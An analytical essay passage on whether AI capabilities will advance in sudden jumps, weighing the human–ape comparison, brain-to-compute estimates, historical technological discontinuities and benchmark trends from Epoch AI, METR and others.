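Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, argues that the human leap came from overcoming a bottleneck that AI training does not have. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die, and only genes carry improvements forward. Humans got around this by passing knowledge on.

Pope estimates the effect by assuming that a brain updates itself twice a second. Over a 20-year generation, that comes to about 1.2 billion updates, compared with one round of genetic change. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000, it keeps the equivalent of 120,000 updates per generation, so it would advance roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes.

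That number is very rough, since nobody knows how to compare an update in a brain with a round of selection, or how much of what people learn is passed on. The bottleneck also seems to have widened slowly. Stone tools changed little for more than a million years, which would be surprising if culture had been 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution from the start. But Pope's argument requires only a very large difference in speed, and the past few thousand years clearly support that.

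AI developers do not waste learning on this scale, because they put much of their computing power into one long training run and keep the result. New models often start from scratch, but this loses much less learning than is lost between human generations. If each model uses ten times as much computing power as the one before, all the earlier models together used only 11 per cent as much as the newest, so reusing all that work would help the new model only a little. Pope says that to recreate the human situation, a developer would have to run a learning process with billions of times more steps than the process that designs it, and then delete what it learned after each round.

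AI also had access to human culture from the start. Early hominins were poor at learning from others and had little worth learning, and each problem made the other harder to solve. Language models train on vast amounts of books, code and conversation, so even a small improvement in learning from text is useful immediately. Ngo adds that our ancestors would have developed more gradually if they could have learned from another species that already had culture. AI can learn from humans in this way, and people can also make up for what it still does badly.

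Yudkowsky replied to Ngo that AI will have thresholds of its own. Human history contained at least one strange threshold, and he thinks the history of AI looks simpler only because most of it hasn't happened yet. The warning is reasonable, but it is a prediction about complicated processes in general, and the particular way humans overtook other apes gives it little support.

### What AI systems could still gain from one another

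Pope was writing about training, but a trained model can also lose what it learns while people use it. During a long task, a model may work out how a company's software behaves, then lose most of that knowledge when the task ends. If a million copies of a model each work for one day, together they gain more than 2,700 years of experience. If the developers could preserve one part in 10,000, the fraction in Pope's example, the model would gain 100 days of experience every day. A reliable method of continual learning, in which a model keeps improving as it works, could therefore widen a bottleneck similar to the one that culture widened for humans.

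Whether it would open suddenly is less clear. Developers already train new models on records of what earlier models did, and they let AI systems keep notes and share files. Even a clumsy method of merging lessons from many copies would be useful before a good one existed. Christiano expects companies to pursue this kind of change early because its value is obvious.

Copying may also bring large gains. Yudkowsky lists ways in which human science wastes effort. People spend decades in education and sleep for a third of their lives, and nobody can copy Einstein. Someone who studies until the age of 25, then works 2,000 hours a year until 65, spends about 14 per cent of those 65 years at work. An AI of equal ability that needed no schooling or rest would do seven times as much in the same period, and thousands of copies of it could run at once.

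Developers can copy weak AI as easily as strong AI, so copying raises the output of every generation of models, not only those at human level. It could still cause an abrupt change if models cross a threshold of reliability. A thousand copies may become far more valuable once they can check one another's work instead of each needing constant supervision. Hominins faced a similar threshold, at which a small improvement in how well they copied one another could turn a shrinking stock of skills into a growing one.

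AI systems can also produce knowledge that people never had. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) cites a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000. It had found the idea by playing against itself, and human players later became more inventive too. Pope accepts that AI could take off quickly by gathering its own data in this way, or by doing AI research. He expects both to be less abrupt than the start of human culture, because neither would suddenly start a process many times faster than anything before it. Go is also an unusually easy case, since a computer can play millions of games a day and the winner is always clear, whereas an AI studying medicine has to wait for patients to respond.

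### Turning brains into computing power

Some forecasters try to quantify the comparison with brains. Yudkowsky gives a crude version of the usual calculation. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with about 1,000 connections that fire up to 100 times a second, which makes 10¹⁶ operations per second. Over 30 years, or about a billion seconds, that is 10²⁵ operations. One might take this as the amount of computing needed to train an AI with adult human abilities.

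The answer depends greatly on what one counts. Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI timelines used six biological comparisons, including one based on all the computation in nervous systems over the course of evolution. That total is many trillions of times larger than the figure for one human lifetime. If an AI needs less innate structure than a baby, or can learn from human writing, even the lifetime figure might be too high. If its training method learns less from each example than a brain does, the lifetime figure might be far too low.

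Yudkowsky himself gives reasons to distrust these conversions. Garry Kasparov played competitively against the chess computer Deep Blue while considering perhaps two moves a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, was far stronger than Kasparov but used 2.8 billion operations a second, less than a three-millionth of the estimate for his brain. The discrepancy is even greater for multiplying large numbers. In 2021, Yudkowsky compared the method to estimating a machine's electricity use from the calories a person eats. Brains and computers use energy so differently that we can infer almost nothing about one from the other.

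The relation between brain size and ability is also hard to infer from animals, because intelligence helps some species more than others. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman notes that test scores are thought to predict success much better among scientists than among people doing simple manual work. A grazing animal with no hands may gain even less from intelligence. An elephant's modest achievements may therefore reflect what selection favored as well as what a brain of that size can do. Shulman tentatively thinks the evidence on brains is compatible with the view, familiar from machine learning, that ability depends on a model's size, its experience and what it is rewarded for.

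Suppose, despite all this, that a threefold increase in neurons turned an ape into a human and that a threefold increase in an AI's size would have a comparable effect. If computing power for training grows fourfold a year, a threefold increase takes nine or ten months. Developers usually give larger models more data as well, and tripling both requires nine times as much computing power, which takes 19 months to reach, with all the sizes in between coming first. An increase that took our ancestors millions of years could therefore take AI less than two years, but it would happen overnight only if somebody had a large amount of unused computing power.

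### An illustrative calculation

The comparison with apes supports a jump in AI only to the extent that the gap between humans and apes would be surprising if AI were going to progress gradually. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes this precise. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose a forecaster initially gives a 20 per cent chance to a large, sudden jump in AI and an 80 per cent chance to gradual progress. If AI makes such jumps, the forecaster thinks humans had a 90 per cent chance of pulling far ahead of other apes in a short time. If AI progress is gradual, that chance depends on whether the human leap came from some feature of evolution that AI lacks, such as what evolution selects for or the loss of learning at death. The chance is still 90 per cent if it did, but 10 per cent otherwise.

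If the forecaster is 75 per cent confident in such an explanation, the probability of the human leap in a gradual world is 70 per cent (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). The revised chance of a jump is then 24 per cent (0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7)).

| Confidence that a feature of evolution absent from AI explains the human leap | Chance of the human leap if AI progress is gradual | Revised chance of a jump in AI |
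|---|---|---|
| 75% | 70% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% | 31% |
| 10% | 18% | 56% |

Christiano made the same point without numbers. The more plausible his explanation was before anyone considered the ape comparison, the less we can learn from that comparison about intelligence in general. Yudkowsky objects that explanations invented to dismiss an awkward example are often less plausible than they sound. This would favor the bottom row if Christiano, Ngo and Pope had invented their explanations for this debate, but anthropologists developed the cultural account of human success to explain human evolution, and there is separate evidence for it. The top two rows therefore seem more reasonable.

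With the numbers in the top row, a forecaster who began at 60 per cent would move only to 66 per cent. The comparison with apes would change neither forecaster's estimate much.

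## Whether AI progress so far has come in jumps

AI's own record is more direct evidence about sudden jumps in AI capability than the history of apes is. People often confuse the claims that AI progress is fast, that it is speeding up, and that it jumps. An index that gains 14 points every year may be rising fast, but it isn't speeding up or jumping. Progress has sped up if the index used to gain 6 points a year and now gains 14, and it has jumped if the index gains 14 points on the day one model comes out. Any of the three could leave people little time to prepare, but the small-change argument predicts jumps.

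### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts studied how often technology has jumped in the past, measuring each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that ten events across 37 trends each clearly equaled more than a century of progress, and another five clearly equaled between ten and 100 years. The researchers' best guess was that a further 48 exceeded ten years, but the earlier trends were too messy for anyone to be confident.

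Nuclear weapons are among the ten. Before them, explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful. Another is the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which in 1858 cut the time to send a short message from over a week to hours. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship.

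These counts overstate how common jumps are. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, 15 of 38 trends had at least one jump equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate, counting doubtful cases. But the researchers mostly picked trends that looked likely to have jumped, so AI Impacts treats the result as a loose upper bound. Some of the trends also span thousands of years, so the chance of a large jump in any one decade is much lower.

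The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Grace puts it around 400 years ahead of its time if ships were growing at a steady or exponential rate. But warship growth had been accelerating, and if that was the real trend, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Measuring jumps in AI poses the same problem, because the AI trend recently changed slope.

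### What the capability indices show

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The highest score rose by about 6 points a year until late 2024. It has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning model appeared. Reasoning models learn to work through a problem in many written steps before answering.

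Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether AI progress had really sped up. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data set and checked how well each curve predicted the later part. On three of four measures, the best description was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with the reasoning-model line starting higher and rising two to three times as steeply. Some smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence for a jump. Those three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so the speed-up may not extend to other areas. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, showed no speed-up, though it had only a year of data from before reasoning models.

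No model has been far above the new line. Of the 13 reasoning models that set records up to June 2026, OpenAI's o1 was the furthest above it, by 1.6 points, or about six weeks of progress at the new rate. Epoch AI fitted the line to those same 13 models, so they couldn't all be far above it, but a single outlier would still be obvious. Extended to early September, the line reaches 165.3. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's new record-holder a score of 166.

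Leads this small mean little because scores get revised. Lee put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but by October its score was 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That 2-point revision is equivalent to seven weeks of progress.

A rival index from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) is less useful for long trends because the company keeps changing the tests. Its September edition put GPT-6 Astra 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July. A company can produce a jump in scores without any new idea by suddenly spending more on each answer. O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, notes that the index's leader in November scored 65 while generating almost four times as much text as the median model, at an average of $26.54 per task.

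### How far ahead was o1?

The arrival of reasoning models is the best candidate for a jump in Epoch AI's data. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.7, which was 8.4 points above the trend line for non-reasoning models at the time (134.3). That line rises 6.4 points a year, so o1 was about 16 months ahead of it. Given the uncertainty in o1's score, the lead could be anywhere from 12 to 18 months.

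But Epoch AI's trend line for ordinary models includes some released after o1. AI Impacts' method is to extrapolate only from earlier progress, and under that method, whether progress jumped depends on where the earlier period ends.

| Record-setting ordinary models used to fit the line | Points per year | o1's lead in points | Lead in earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten, up to February 2025 | 6.4 | 8.4 | 16 months |
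| The eight released before o1 | 5.4 | 9.3 | 21 months |
| The five released before any reasoning model | 2.3 | 12.9 | 5.6 years |

The last row is probably too high. It depends heavily on GPT-4, which was so strong for March 2023 that no model beat its score for almost a year. This makes the progress that followed look slow. Ordinary models also improved quickly in the autumn of 2024, so reasoning doesn't explain all of the progress in that period. One to two years seems the fairest estimate, and even the highest figure is well short of ten years.

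GPT-4 may have been a bigger jump. It scored 13 points more than the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a descendant of OpenAI's previous model. That is about two years of progress at the later rate of 6.4 points a year. But the index has hardly any data from before GPT-4, so there is no earlier trend to compare it with.

A 16-month lead in AI could still matter more than a longer lead in shipbuilding. o1 was 8.4 points above the ordinary trend, which is slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and the best ordinary model 19 months later.

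### Longer tasks and paid projects

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures progress by the length of the tasks models can finish. It times skilled people on each task, then finds the task length at which a model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the model's 50 per cent time horizon. METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, a 3.3-fold increase per year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a newer estimate of a doubling every four months, or an eightfold increase per year.

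Steady gains in reliability can produce rapid growth in the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured in hours of work, without dramatic changes inside the models. If a model makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps and any mistake ruins the task, it has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. Cutting the error rate to half a per cent raises that to about 138 steps. Each halving of the error rate doubles the number of steps.

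The speed-up in task length seems solid, but the lengths themselves are less certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3.

It is less certain that the trend describes ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons projected from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 per cent reliability, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the four-month doubling time holds, work inside OpenAI is about 20 months behind the benchmarks. Naam thinks the gap is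 growing.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that progress remained exponential on some abilities but that models were weaker on tasks that needed judgment. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

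The Remote Labor Index is a set of paid freelance projects, which are closer to real work. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the best success rate on it was 2.5 per cent in October 2025. Claude Opus 4.8, released in late May 2026, reached 8.3 per cent, and Claude Fable 5, released 12 days later, reached 16.1 per cent. The rate had already been doubling about every four months, so although a new model can look like a jump, the near-doubling between these two equalled about four months of progress at the earlier pace.

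### Whether simple ideas brought large gains

Overall progress can look smooth even when a few ideas account for most of it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to estimate how much individual improvements contributed. An earlier study had estimated that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000. Gundlach's team removed well-known improvements from small models and measured how much worse the models became. These improvements explained less than a tenfold gain, and others described in the literature added less than another tenfold.

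The researchers found much of the missing gain when they trained models of different sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, had only a modest advantage over the older LSTM design in small models, but the advantage grew with computing power. Including this effect, the researchers could account for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers. They extrapolated the total from fairly small experiments, so the exact number is uncertain.

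The transformer is the best support in AI's record for the new-algorithm version of the small-change argument. It can be explained in a few pages, and it seems to have contributed more than all the other ideas combined. It didn't cause a large jump, because researchers found it in 2017, when training runs were small, and its value grew as they spent more on training. Progress would have been more abrupt if they had found it later, so Ngo's question about whether developers will overlook powerful changes is still a good one, though they did not overlook the transformer for long.

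Training models to reason is a second simple idea with a large effect. Developers give a model problems with checkable answers and reinforce whatever it did when it got them right. Epoch AI warns against crediting this change alone, because developers also began spending more computing power on each answer at about the same time. Much of the benefit came as faster progress after the first discovery, as Grace also found with superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. The first of a new family of superconductors, found in 1986, worked at around 30 degrees above absolute zero, barely ahead of the trend. Related materials passed 90 degrees a year later and 125 by 1988.

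### Emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, meaning abilities that larger language models had and smaller ones lacked. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed near zero as models grew, then rose sharply. Many people took this as proof that AI advances in unpredictable jumps.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring caused most of the suddenness. If a ten-digit answer earns credit only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time scores 0.1 per cent. At 80 per cent accuracy per digit it scores 11 per cent, and at 95 per cent it scores 60 per cent. Gradual improvement can therefore look like a jump in the score. In one large collection of tasks, more than 92 per cent of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing or close to it.

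The dispute has since become much less heated. Giving partial credit removes many of the jumps, but not all. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that, even with smoother scoring, models did no better than guessing on some tasks until their general skill at predicting text passed a certain point. All-or-nothing scoring is also sometimes appropriate, since a program with one serious bug may be useless. Some individual abilities still improve very quickly. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 per cent of games at its basic difficulty. An index that averages different abilities can look smooth if they improve at different times.

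### Why a threshold could still lie ahead

The most worrying recent evidence is about progress speeding up rather than jumping. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic, which makes Claude. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

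Epoch AI's public scores partly support this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, and by about 22 a year from then until June 2026. But Anthropic began the second period 5 points below the line for the whole industry and ended it slightly above, so over a third of the gain came from catching up. For the industry as a whole, the pace was about 15 points a year both before and after GPT-5. Splitting the data at GPT-5 Pro, released two months later, gives an increase from 13 to 18 points a year, so noise in the scores could be obscuring a recent speed-up.

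A real speed-up would matter much more if it compounded. Suppose the index gains 7 points in the first six months, then 14, 28 and 56 in the following six-month periods. It would gain 105 points in two years, which would have taken seven and a half years at the old rate, without a jump at any point. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, warns that simple extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Such extrapolations often fail, and AI Impacts points out that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast or far enough to dominate the world.

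A true jump could also follow a smooth record. For about 80 years, passenger ships crossed the Atlantic a little faster each decade. Aeroplanes were meanwhile improving much more quickly, but they had no effect on the record because they could not fly 1,600 miles without landing. In 1919 one crossed the Atlantic at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Nobody could have predicted this from the record for ships, but anyone following the speed and range of aeroplanes could have.

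AI could have a threshold of this kind if some valuable job, such as running a research programme without human help, needs several abilities at once. Judgment may be holding models back, and so may learning from experience, which AI struggled with in a board-game test described in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If the missing abilities improve steadily, the amount of research that AI can do alone might stay near zero and then rise very quickly. AI Impacts answers that people can usually fill in for whatever a new technology does badly, so most of its value arrives before it can work alone. That answer is weaker where people are too slow to keep up with thousands of AI systems working at once.
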